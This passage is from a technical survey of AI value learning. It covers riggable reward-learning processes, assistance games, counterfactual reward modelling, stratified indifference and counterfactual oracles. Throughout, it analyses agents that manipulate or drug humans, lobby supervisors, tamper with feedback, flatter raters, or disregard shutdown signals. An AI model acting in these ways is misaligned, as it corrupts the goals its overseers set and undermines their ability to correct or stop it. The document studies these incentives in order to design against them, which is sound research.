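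The paper's own definition is weaker because it fixes only the average reward function, and the result can fail under it. The following counterexample is not in the paper. An agent chooses action a or b and then sees a fair coin toss. After a, heads gives it reward function 1 and tails gives it reward function 2. After b, heads gives it reward function 3 and tails gives it reward function 4.

| Reward function | a, heads | a, tails | b, heads | b, tails |
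|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | −6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | −6 | 4 |

Functions 1 and 2 have the same average as functions 3 and 4, so the process meets the paper's definition of unriggable. All four functions rate both outcomes of a above both outcomes of b, but the agent chooses b because it scores 0 after a and 4 after b. The published proof assumes that the thresholds average in the same way as the functions, but this can be impossible when different mixtures of functions have the same average. Designers can avoid the problem by requiring each function's probability to be independent of the policy. Every uninfluenceable process meets this requirement. When the only functions are the banker and doctor functions, the requirement is equivalent to unriggability.

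The main theorem on sacrifice is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving averages. One direction of the theorem depends on the result for unriggable processes, so it needs the same stricter requirement.

The proof in the other direction constructs the relabelling, as the child's case illustrates. The mother will again say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose the new banker function gives 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the new doctor function gives −1 and 0 for the same actions. Asking the father is better by 1 under both functions. The child still asks the mother, because that leads to the banker function and a score of 1, while asking the father leads to the doctor function and a score of 0.

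The theorem shows that nothing in a riggable learning rule prevents such losses, so an agent avoids them only if its particular reward functions happen not to produce them. In the original example, for instance, asking either parent carries no penalty, so the child picks the easy career but loses nothing under either reward function.

An appendix to the paper shows how to make any riggable process unriggable. Designers choose a default policy and add a correction to the reward functions that follow other actions, so that the average reward function stays what it would have been under the default. Suppose the default is to ask the mother, who will say "banker", while the father would say "doctor". The correction after asking the father is the banker function minus the doctor function, which added to the doctor function gives the banker function. In the version where asking the mother carries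 a penalty of 1, the child now asks the father and becomes a banker, scoring 10.

The method resembles the compensation used to make an agent indifferent, but it adds a reward function instead of a constant, which can distort the goal. If the default always leads to reward function R, while another action leads to R or R′ with equal probability, the corrected functions after that action are 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ and 1/2 R + 1/2 R′. The first rewards the agent for scoring low on R′, which neither R nor R′ does.

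### The conflict with correction at run time

Designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to decide in advance which facts determine the goal. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process that humans can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. People usually correct an agent because of something it has done, so an agent that can foresee their reaction can choose its actions to get the correction it wants.

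Suppose the child's rule is to follow the father, who will say "doctor", unless a supervisor decides that the mother, who will say "banker", is the better guide. If the child stays quiet, there is a 10% chance that the supervisor will choose the mother, and the expected score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. If lobbying the supervisor raises the chance to 60%, the expected score is 6.4. The child therefore has a reason to lobby, whichever parent is the better guide. The designers could remove that reason by fixing the father as the source, but then they couldn't correct the choice if they later learned that he was unreliable. An indifferent agent would accept the supervisor's decision without trying to influence it, but would make no effort to find out which parent was right.

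The designers also have to define exactly what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. The paper notes that this may require solving the symbol grounding problem (how to tie the symbols in a program to the things they stand for), which it leaves open.

Small changes to what an agent can do may also break a process that was sound. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward by granting access to users who enter the right password. The process is uninfluenceable when the bot can only check passwords, and it stays uninfluenceable if the bot can also ask users to enter them. But if the bot can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling every user the password and then letting them in.

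Designers could instead give the agent a prior under which it cannot influence its goal. The commenter who raised the smiling example warned that if the agent can in fact influence its goal, such a prior requires strange assumptions about the world and might lead to unsafe or very inefficient behaviour. The ghost and the self-altering answers are examples of such assumptions.

There may also be no suitable fact for the goal to depend on. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one reader thought that many narrow human values, such as whether someone is having a nice time, already exist when the agent starts. But the reader argued that preferences about the long-term future do not yet exist in enough detail to act on, and that people could form them only through long reflection. Another replied that these values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, since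 otherwise nobody would have a reason to care how the reflection turned out. If the first reader is right, an agent that takes part in the reflection could influence a goal defined by its result.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change. In the child's example, if the mother is only one percentage point more likely than the father to say "banker", the child gains 0.09 by asking her, so a penalty of 0.1 for asking her would be enough to stop it. But the gain also grows with the difference between the two rewards. If the reward for banking were 1,000, the same one-point difference would produce a gain of almost 10. Designers would therefore have to limit both the agent's influence over its goal and how much more reward one goal can offer than another.

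## Treating the human's goal as fixed but unknown

An uninfluenceable learning process needs a fact that the agent cannot affect, and an obvious candidate is what the human already wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the human's goal as such a fact in its model, which later papers usually call an assistance game.

The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act, assumes the behaviour is close to optimal, and infers the reward function behind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in this approach. If a robot infers that a person wants coffee in the morning, it should fetch the coffee, not start wanting coffee itself. And someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because she won't stop to show the robot where the spare beans are.

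### How the game works

A human and a robot play a game whose reward function is determined by a parameter θ, drawn at random before the first move. Only the human sees θ, but both know how likely each value was. At every step they observe the state s, take actions a_H (the human) and a_R (the robot), and see each other's action. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The robot can learn about θ only from the human's actions, and neither player can change it.

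Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. In the paper's example, the human makes two items and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot assumes she makes whatever is worth most on its own, it would infer from two staples that θ is below 0.5. It would then act on the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. By the same reasoning, she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

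Computing the best pair of policies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the problem reduces to planning for a single agent, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over beliefs is still too slow while the robot is working. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version with repeated rounds. Most earlier experiments used about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) works in an environment with around 10^400.

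### Why changing the answer gains nothing

Cake or Death becomes an assistance game if θ has two possible values. As in the model of Abel and colleagues, the human's answer is only evidence about a goal that is already fixed. With one cake, three deaths and even odds, acting immediately again scores 1.5, while asking an honest question scores 2. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any of the papers.

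Now suppose the robot can first give the human a drug that it knows will turn a fraction f of her "cake" answers into "death". If she says "death", Bayes' rule puts the probability that death is her real goal at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5f), or 1/(1 + f). With f = 0.8, that is 5/9, so killing has an expected value of 3 × 5/9, or about 1.67. She says "death" 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time she says "cake", and the robot bakes, certain that cake is her goal. Its expected score is 0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.6. For any f, the expected score is 2 − f/2, which falls as the drug gets stronger.

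A drug that reversed every answer would leave the score at 2, since the robot would take each answer to mean its opposite. The robot would have no reason to avoid using the drug unless the reward function counted drugging people as a harm. It can gain only from changes that make her answers more informative, such as letting her sleep before it asks.

### When the model of the human is wrong

Armstrong objects that the game wrongly assumes that people know their own values and act on them rationally, or with errors of a known kind. He imagines a robot whose first move can be to manipulate the human, for example with a trick, a drug, brain surgery or effective propaganda. If it does, she then pursues θ′ perfectly, and otherwise she pursues θ. The robot can predict all of this correctly and still have to decide what her behaviour implies about her goal.

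The robot might conclude that manipulation damages the human's reasoning and that her goal is still θ, but her behaviour alone cannot establish this. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) recounts a result, credited to Armstrong and Mindermann and to Christiano, that even infinite data will not reveal a person's reward function if her way of planning could be anything. Any behaviour could come from a goal pursued well or from a different goal pursued badly. The robot therefore needs extra assumptions about which of its actions are manipulative, and Armstrong points out that if it could already classify them all, there would be no problem to solve.

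Alternatively, the robot might treat her as rational throughout. Her reward function would then have to be conditional, such as "cake if nobody drugs me, death if somebody does". The original definition excludes such functions because, under it, reward depends only on the current state and actions. Designers could allow them by letting reward depend on the whole history.

In the example, if the drug always makes her answer "death", the robot's two hypotheses become "cake unless drugged, then death" and "death either way". Asking her honestly still scores 2. Drugging her and killing three people scores 3 under both hypotheses, so the robot chooses that plan. If she really wanted cake in half the cases, the plan's true value is 1.5.

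The robot has followed the rules of probability and has not changed θ, so its learning process still counts as uninfluenceable. But in practice it has chosen her goal. A reply in the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* calls the method bias free in principle but not in practice.

A compound function also has no natural scale. Her behaviour after the drug would be the same whether three deaths counted as 2 or as 300, so the robot's prior determines the scale. If they counted as 2, the robot would value drugging her and asking her equally. Armstrong suggests that designers might choose scales that remove the incentive to influence her, much as in the indifference methods, but they would first need a way to recognise compound functions.

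A robot that overlooked the drug's effect would be less dangerous than one that predicted the effect but misinterpreted it. The first robot would expect honest answers with or without the drug and score both plans at 2, so it would have no reason either to drug her or to avoid doing so.

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, observe that if small errors in the model can lead to catastrophic mistakes about the reward, the whole approach looks ill-fated. In the 2016 paper's simulations, the robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately reliable. If it assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing, and if it assumed perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same demonstration.

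### Whether the goal exists before the agent acts

Even a perfect model of the human doesn't help if there is no θ to find. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, the reader who thought that long-run preferences emerge only through reflection argued that such preferences can't cause present behaviour. The algorithm a person's brain runs produces her behaviour now, but it would produce a coherent view of how the universe should go only after long reflection. Because that view would come later, it can't cause what she does today. On this argument, inverse reinforcement learning gets the causal order wrong for these preferences, since it explains behaviour by values. The reader added that anyone who trusted the reflection enough to take values from it might as well use it to decide directly what the AI should do.

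The reader who held that values are implicit in the algorithm conceded that one can interpret the same brain as pursuing several incompatible goals, but thought that some interpretations are more natural than others and that a preference for simple explanations should pick out the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue against this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Armstrong also gives the example of someone who forcibly injects a person with heroin and could then describe her simply as a maximiser of opioid-receptor activity, though the actual person is much more complex.

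De Font-Reaulx (2025) partly defends the assumption that people's values already exist in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He defines someone's value for an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never considered. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because he can infer this from more basic values, such as health. By the same reasoning, a machine could infer that people would not want a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

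Treating the goal as fixed but unknown works well where the person's basic values are clear and the rest follows from them, but less well where their judgement depends on how they encounter the question. Armstrong's 2017 post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* describes a 1950 survey in which Americans answered two questions about press freedom.

| Order of the questions | Let communist journalists report freely from the USA | Let American journalists report freely from the USSR |
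|---|---|---|
| Communist journalists first | 36% | 66% |
| American journalists first | 73% | 90% |

A large share of the respondents would have supported or opposed communist reporters depending on which question came first. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what their real values were, and compares it to asking whether Argentina really won the 1986 World Cup. He supposes that, for most of them, each question brought to mind one of two loose ideas, press freedom or national loyalty. There are several ways to make such values precise, and choosing among them is a value judgement. For instance, if people's values differ when they are drunk and sober, somebody who is probably sober has to decide whether the drunk values count.

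People do have some settled values, and de Font-Reaulx's scorpion is a good example. The survey does not show otherwise. But on a matter like the one in the survey, an AI that chooses the order of its questions could move the answers by 37 percentage points, and no earlier fact would determine which answer it should correct for.

### When the person changes

An agent that believes θ is fixed can explain a person's change of mind only by treating some of her answers as errors. Suppose it expects her to misspeak 10% of the time. She says "death" ten times, thinks again, and says "cake" ten times. The two sets of answers cancel, so the agent gives even odds to each. It then kills three people, because that scores 1.5 and the alternative scores 0.5. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses this problem and recommends collecting people's moral judgements repeatedly over time to see whether and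 how they shift.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that θ is fixed. In its model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, θ stands for the person's current cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she rates the AI's actions. After each action a, the world state and θ change to s′ and θ′ with joint probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). The AI may therefore change what the person wants, not just its estimate of what she wants.

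Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any step. If one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the designers can use that policy. Otherwise, the problem is what Carroll and colleagues call normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which reward functions count.

The paper's main example is Bob, whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. If it does, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he is his natural self. Natural Bob values inaction at 10 and exposure at −100, while influenced Bob values inaction at −100 and exposure at 100. Over three steps, starting with natural Bob, the paper's eight notions of alignment give these results.

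| Notion | What scores each step | Exposing Bob every time | Doing nothing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 | Expose |
| Final reward | Bob as he ends up | 300 | 30 | Expose |
| Initial reward | Bob as he starts | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have been without the AI | −300 | 30 | Do nothing |
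| Constrained real-time | Bob at that step, if his preferences develop as they would without the AI | Forbidden | 30 | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Bob at that step, looking only one step ahead | −100 at the first step | 10 at the first step | Do nothing |
| Privileged | Whichever Bob the designers choose | −300 or 300 | 30 or −300 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob who could exist | Forbidden | 30 by natural Bob | Do nothing |

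ParetoUD, a proposal by Carroll and colleagues, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable reward function. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without scoring lower under another. Natural Bob rates any exposure below inaction, so inaction is the only option left.

Six of the eight notions leave Bob alone, at least if the designers privilege natural Bob, but other examples count against most of those six. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the initial-reward agent keeps him one, even if he later changes his mind, and the myopic agent keeps feeding him theories for as long as he believes them. An assistance game scores every step by the θ drawn at the start, so it would treat Bob much as the initial-reward notion does. In another example, which the paper takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit,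 Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The initial-reward, natural-shifts and myopic agents all push him into it. A myopic recommender also serves clickbait, because the click is rewarded immediately and the loss of trust comes later. The constrained notion and ParetoUD avoid these mistakes, mostly because their agents do nothing in these cases.

Doing nothing can be wrong too. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is energised she is glad of it. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so no such formula can make the AI both leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. The argument assumes that the numbers leave out whatever makes the cases different. Carroll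 and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could ever elicit all the missing information.

Designers who make θ part of the world's state and write one reward function that depends on it must still choose a notion of alignment first. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a function can always be written, at worst by including the whole history in the state, but the most natural way to write it gives the real-time notion. A defender of real-time reward might reply that natural Bob would rate exposure lower than −100 if it were really bad for him. Influenced Bob could then raise his own figure, natural Bob could lower his again, and this could continue without end.

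According to the paper, the two notions that leave Bob open to influence, real-time reward and final reward, both appear in existing systems. Recommender systems trained on engagement resemble real-time reward. Standard training of language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then get a better rating by flattering them or hiding information.

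Recent critics go further than Carroll and colleagues. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that what AI should align with can change and depends partly on the AI, and that designers should model how preferences form. It draws on existing work in economics, political science and decision theory, but a model of how Bob's preferences form would still not settle which version of Bob should count. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether people have utility functions at all. If some values cannot be compared, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, a person may not have one. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If she had no exchange rate between paperclips and staples, the robot would still settle on an average θ and start production based on it.

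## Learning the goal that would have been stated had the agent not acted

Designers can ask what goal a person would have given the agent if it had not interfered, and so may not need to settle what her real utility function is. Armstrong and colleagues introduce this idea as a third instruction in their envelope example. Under the first two, the agent's goal is either one written an hour ago, which it can only discover, or one due in an hour, which it can write itself.

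The third instruction is to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is not evidence of what somebody else would have written, so the agent gains nothing by writing it.

Everitt and colleagues compare the idea to a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which people write down their values, put them in an envelope and hide it, leaving the agent to infer the contents from whatever evidence it can find. Unlike Bostrom's message, the one in the third instruction may never exist, so the agent has to work out what it would have been.

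### Turning any learning process into an uninfluenceable one

The third instruction can be applied to any learning process. Designers choose a default policy d, such as doing nothing. For each environment μ, they take the histories that d would produce there and the probabilities that the original process would give each reward function after those histories. The average is

Q(R|μ) = sum over h of P(h|d,μ) × P(R|h).

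Q depends on the environment and the default policy but not on what the agent actually does. The new process is therefore uninfluenceable.

If the child choosing between banking and medicine would ask the mother by default, Q gives the banker function probability 1 wherever she would say "banker", whatever the father would say. A child who already knows the mother's answer therefore knows its goal before asking anyone, and asking the father doesn't change that goal.

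The construction also handles both versions of Cake or Death if the default is to ask the programmer honestly. When the agent foresees the answer "cake", cake is its goal whether or not it asks, so killing scores 0 and baking scores 1. When it can't foresee the answer, it still asks. Rewiring people to answer at random now scores 1.5 instead of 2, because their new answers give no information about what they would have said.

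### Two parents in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the second square from the left in the middle row. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money is directly north of the agent and a stethoscope directly south. The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

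The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its reward function. Until then, the standard agent gives each of the two possible reward functions a probability of 1/2. The counterfactual agent uses the default policy "east, east, east", which leads to the mother and then into the wall, so its goal is whatever the mother would say. Armstrong and colleagues also treat her answer as correct when they score both agents.

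Armstrong and colleagues trained the agents by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation from repeated trials. The 36 situations combined twelve squares with three states of belief (banker, doctor or undecided). The agents took a random exploratory action 10% of the time and had at most ten steps per episode. The team repeated the training 1,000 times for each set-up.

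| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Score | Standard agent | Score by its own process | Score by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Takes the money | 9.9 | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 |
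| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent can predict the mother's answer, but its learning process updates only when the agent hears it. The agent therefore spends four extra turns walking to her and back, which lowers its total reward by 0.4 under either reward function.

In the second case, the agent avoids asking a question whose answer it can also predict. While it is undecided, the money counts for half its value, so going north scores 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking either parent would leave it with the doctor function and a much lower score. The doctor function is the correct one, and it gives the money no value, so the agent only loses a turn by going north.

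When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The trip takes three turns, so the agent expects to score 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. But half the time the parents disagree, and the agent collects the wrong object and scores −0.3, which lowers its actual average to 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the five-turn trip to the mother and scores 9.5 or 0.5.

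If the parents are certain to agree, the counterfactual agent asks the father too, since his answer reveals the mother's. The default policy determines the agent's goal but not which actions it takes.

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, because correctness is defined by that agent's own learning process. If Armstrong and colleagues had treated the father's answer as correct, the scores in the third case would have been 5.2 for the standard agent and 2.25 for the counterfactual one. The experiment shows how the construction stops the agent from asking pointless questions or deliberately staying ignorant, but it can't show that the mother was the right person to ask.

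The counterfactual agent also has no strong incentive to learn. In the third case, taking the money without asking would have scored 4.9, only 0.1 less than asking the mother. If she had stood one square further away, asking would have scored 4.8, so the agent would not have asked.

### Feedback that a safe policy would have received

Everitt and colleagues apply the same idea to reward modelling, in which a program infers a reward function from people's feedback while the agent is acting. They call this counterfactual reward modelling. In their grid world, a user values each rock and each diamond at either +1 or −1, and the agent doesn't know which. It can visit an expert, who will tell it the true values, or a fool, who will say that both are worth +1. The reward model uses whatever values it is given, so an ordinary agent usually gets the most reward by visiting the fool and collecting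 everything.

The counterfactual agent evaluates a plan in four steps.

- It predicts the states and feedback that the plan would produce.
- It uses them to update its beliefs about the user and the world.
- It predicts the feedback that a chosen safe policy would have received instead, and gives only that feedback to the reward model.
- It scores the states from its actual plan by the resulting reward function.

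Under the safe policy here, the agent stays in the left half of the grid, where it can reach the expert but not the fool. The grid contains three rocks and one diamond. If the user wants diamonds and not rocks, an agent that trusts the fool assigns a value of 4 to collecting all four objects, although the true value is 1 − 3 = −2. The counterfactual agent assigns −2 to that plan even if it has visited the fool, and assigns 1 to collecting only the diamond.

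This agent has an incentive to make real feedback more informative, because it needs evidence about the user to predict the hypothetical feedback. An assistance game creates the same incentive, but its agent must interpret all feedback correctly, including feedback it has tampered with. If the designers mistakenly told that agent to trust the expert and the fool equally, it might ask both and average their answers. In the counterfactual design, the reward model uses only feedback from the safe policy, so it doesn't need to correct for the agent's influence. The agent still needs a sound model of the user to predict that feedback, so the design reduces the designers' burden but doesn't remove it.

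Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compare this design with two simpler ones. Suppose an agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but its reward model does not yet reflect this. If the agent judges plans by the feedback received so far, it will steal. If it judges them by the feedback it expects to receive, it foresees the correction but also has a reason to tamper with that feedback. A counterfactual agent also looks ahead, but has no such reason to tamper. It will refrain from stealing only if the default policy would have led people to give feedback relevant to theft.

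### Stratified learning

Armstrong (2017), in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, had already used a default action to repair his indifference method. If people will choose between utility functions u and v, and d is the default, an action a scores

P(u|d) × E_u(u|a) + P(v|d) × E_v(v|a).

P(u|d) is the probability that people would choose the utility function u if the AI took the default action. E_u(u|a) is the expected value of u after action a, counting only the worlds in which people would have chosen u under the default. The AI evaluates each world using the utility function people would have chosen there under the default, even if its action changes what they choose.

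Armstrong tests the formula on a lottery similar to the coin toss on which an earlier indifference correction failed. People are equally likely to choose u or v, and the AI has a ticket with a 10% chance of winning. If it wins, it will use the money to raise the chosen function to 1. If it loses, u stays at 0 and v at 0.5. The AI can also force people to choose u if the ticket wins and v if it loses. Forcing the choice this way raises its expected score to 1 under one ordinary indifference correction and to 0.75 under another.

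| Worlds in which people would have chosen | Score if the AI leaves them alone | Score if it forces the choice |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| v | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.3 |

Forcing the choice does not make the ticket more likely to win in the worlds that belong to u, and it diverts the winnings to u in the worlds that belong to v, so the AI leaves people alone.

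The loss of 0.025 arises because the later AI follows the choice people actually made, even if the earlier AI forced it. Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent is unstable, since it has an incentive to control its future self. The agent in counterfactual reward modelling pursues the same hypothetical goal throughout, so its earlier and later plans agree.

### Oracles that predict as if nobody will read the answer

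Researchers have applied the same reasoning to oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions can choose a prediction that comes true because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove this incentive by hiding a small random fraction of the answers from everybody. In each such case, called an erasure, an automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The oracle gets no reward when people see its answer.

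If F is the quantity to predict and o is the oracle's answer, a suitable reward after an erasure is −(F − o)². The oracle maximises its expected reward by answering with the expected value of F. Because it earns reward only after erasures, this is the value expected when nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was hidden, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When it was public, each company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the profit the network had predicted. The network's error fell to zero only on hidden predictions.

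Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw a prediction. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6, but once investors read this, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do best to announce 10.5, because the company would then earn 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is wrong about the public outcome because it has no incentive to make its prediction come true.

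The oracle learns from real erasures, so it can check its predictions against what happens. This advantage depends on what people do after an erasure. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment even when the answer is erased, because otherwise there is no result to score the answer against. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world shaped by the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. People then see every answer, but the oracle must reason about erasures that never happen.

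### Choosing the default policy

The learned goal may be empty if the default is for the agent to do nothing, even though that default seems neutral. People write instructions because they have an agent to instruct, so they might have written none if nobody had switched the agent on.

The default can also be a policy that does nothing but learn human values, as Armstrong suggests in the forum post *stratified learning and action*. The real agent would then act on the values that this policy would have found. Even a terrible learning policy might work as the default, he points out in *simplified explanation of stratification*. Suppose the default is to take people apart to see what they prefer. If the preferences it would discover include not being taken apart, the agent leaves people intact and tries to deduce what the procedure would have revealed.

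That reasoning assumes the terrible procedure would have produced the right answer. A learner that would question people for days without letting them sleep, or drug them, might have obtained a goal they never held, and the real agent would then pursue it. Everitt and colleagues prefer a policy trained to below-human competence in a sealed simulation. Such a policy is less likely to manipulate anyone, but it may discover less. Everitt and Hutter mention random and information-seeking policies as other candidates, but none of these papers gives a general way to choose among these policies.

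A default policy also removes only the agent's own influence. If an advertiser or another AI would have manipulated people while the agent did nothing, the agent adopts their manipulated answer as its goal. One commenter on the stratification post therefore wanted a richer set of hypothetical worlds, including ones in which humanity survives indefinitely, because an agent can't learn what people would eventually have wanted from a world in which they die out.

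### Estimating what never happened

The agent observes the default world only if it happens to follow the default policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore use Judea Pearl's account of counterfactuals, which updates a causal model with evidence of what happened and then uses the model to predict what would have happened under another policy. An agent that has explored the whole grid can work out whom the safe policy would have met. To learn this way, the agent has to simulate the default policy and retrain the reward model on the results, in principle at every step.

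More computation won't help if the evidence fits several causal models. In the chess game, the agent can swap its two possible reward functions before a coin decides which side it plays. Suppose the default is not to swap, but the agent swaps and the coin lands heads, so it plays white. If swapping has no effect on the coin, it would have landed heads anyway, and the agent wants white to win. If swapping reverses the coin, it would have landed tails without the swap, and the agent wants white not to win. An agent that believes the reversing model will swap and then lose on purpose.

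Both models predict a fair coin after either action, so the agent can't distinguish them however many tosses it observes. Most people would reject the reversing model at once, but the agent can do so only if its prior already counts against that model. It is much harder to choose between models of what a person would have said in a conversation that never took place.

### A hypothetical person who knows less

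If the goal is what a person would have stated had the agent not acted, it cannot reflect anything the person learns from the agent. Suppose an agent managing a building project discovers that a cheap insulating material is toxic. It tells the owner, who asks for a different one. Without the agent, nobody would have found out and the owner would have asked for the cheap material, so the agent's goal is still to use it.

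How much this matters depends on what the owner would have said. If she would have asked for a safe house at low cost, the agent can use its discovery and avoid the material, but if she would have named the material, the goal includes her mistake. Designers therefore have a reason to collect broad feedback about what people value, including in situations they have not faced.

Everitt and Hutter identify a related drawback. An agent that learns from real feedback can ask about anything it is unsure of. A counterfactual agent can also ask, but the reply affects its goal only as evidence of what people would have said under the default policy. If that policy would never have raised the subject, there may be no hypothetical answer to discover.

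### Corrections that count only as evidence

In Armstrong's account of stratification, the agent adopts a change people make to its goal only if they would have made it had the agent not acted. It therefore ignores a change they make because they have seen it behave badly.

Designers sometimes want an agent to learn the goal that would have been stated had it not acted. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food and then tells it to order fast food. In one version, the assistant has soothed her worries about her health because that makes her easier to satisfy. A counterfactual rule disregards her new request if she would not have made it without the soothing. But it would also disregard the request if the assistant had shown her accurate test results and she had sensibly relaxed her diet in response. Armstrong concedes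 that a diagram of causes and effects probably can't show whether people are learning from an AI or being manipulated by it.

Shutdown is a more serious case. Commenting on Armstrong's proposal, Jessica Taylor divided people into the patient, who would leave an idle AI running, and the impatient, who would switch it off. The stratified agent shuts down only if it concludes that its owners are impatient. Suppose 10% of owners are impatient, and the agent does something so alarming that any owner would press the button. The agent then learns nothing about its owners' patience from the press. It still thinks there is a 90% chance that they would have left an idle AI running, so it may ignore the signal. Armstrong agreed that the agent would sometimes do this. Taylor also suspected that people would hardly ever shut down an AI that did nothing, in which case the agent would almost never have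 a reason to obey.

Everitt and colleagues are more optimistic, expecting genuine feedback to update a counterfactual agent's goal as its user intends, provided the agent's model is good enough. They also expect the agent to protect the user's ability to give feedback. Their argument works for feedback that reveals a lasting preference, since a user who says "diamonds, not rocks" would probably have told the safe policy the same thing. It fails when a user presses the off button because of what this agent has just done, since the safe policy would not have done it.

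An agent with a badly chosen default policy has no reason to welcome a better one, so corrections to the design itself need separate treatment. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent should plan as if its reward model and its method of counterfactual inference will never change. Like their TI-ignoring agent, it would accept repairs to those parts but have no reason to keep them repairable.

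## When the source of the goal predicts the agent

In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, somebody wrote down the agent's goal and put it in an envelope an hour ago. Nothing the agent does now can change what was written, but the writer may have chosen the goal by predicting what the agent would do. In that case, the agent's decision is evidence about what the envelope contains.

We found no published work that applies subjunctive dependence directly to value learning. The ideas below come from decision theory, and the example connecting them to value learning is illustrative, as are its numbers.

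Yesterday a parent predicted whether her child would choose X or Y today, then sealed the child's career goal in a note. Whichever option the child chooses, there is a 90% chance that the parent predicted it correctly. If she predicted X, she wrote "banker", a goal worth 10, and if she predicted Y, she wrote "doctor", a goal worth 1. Choosing X subtracts 1 from that value under either goal and has no other effect.

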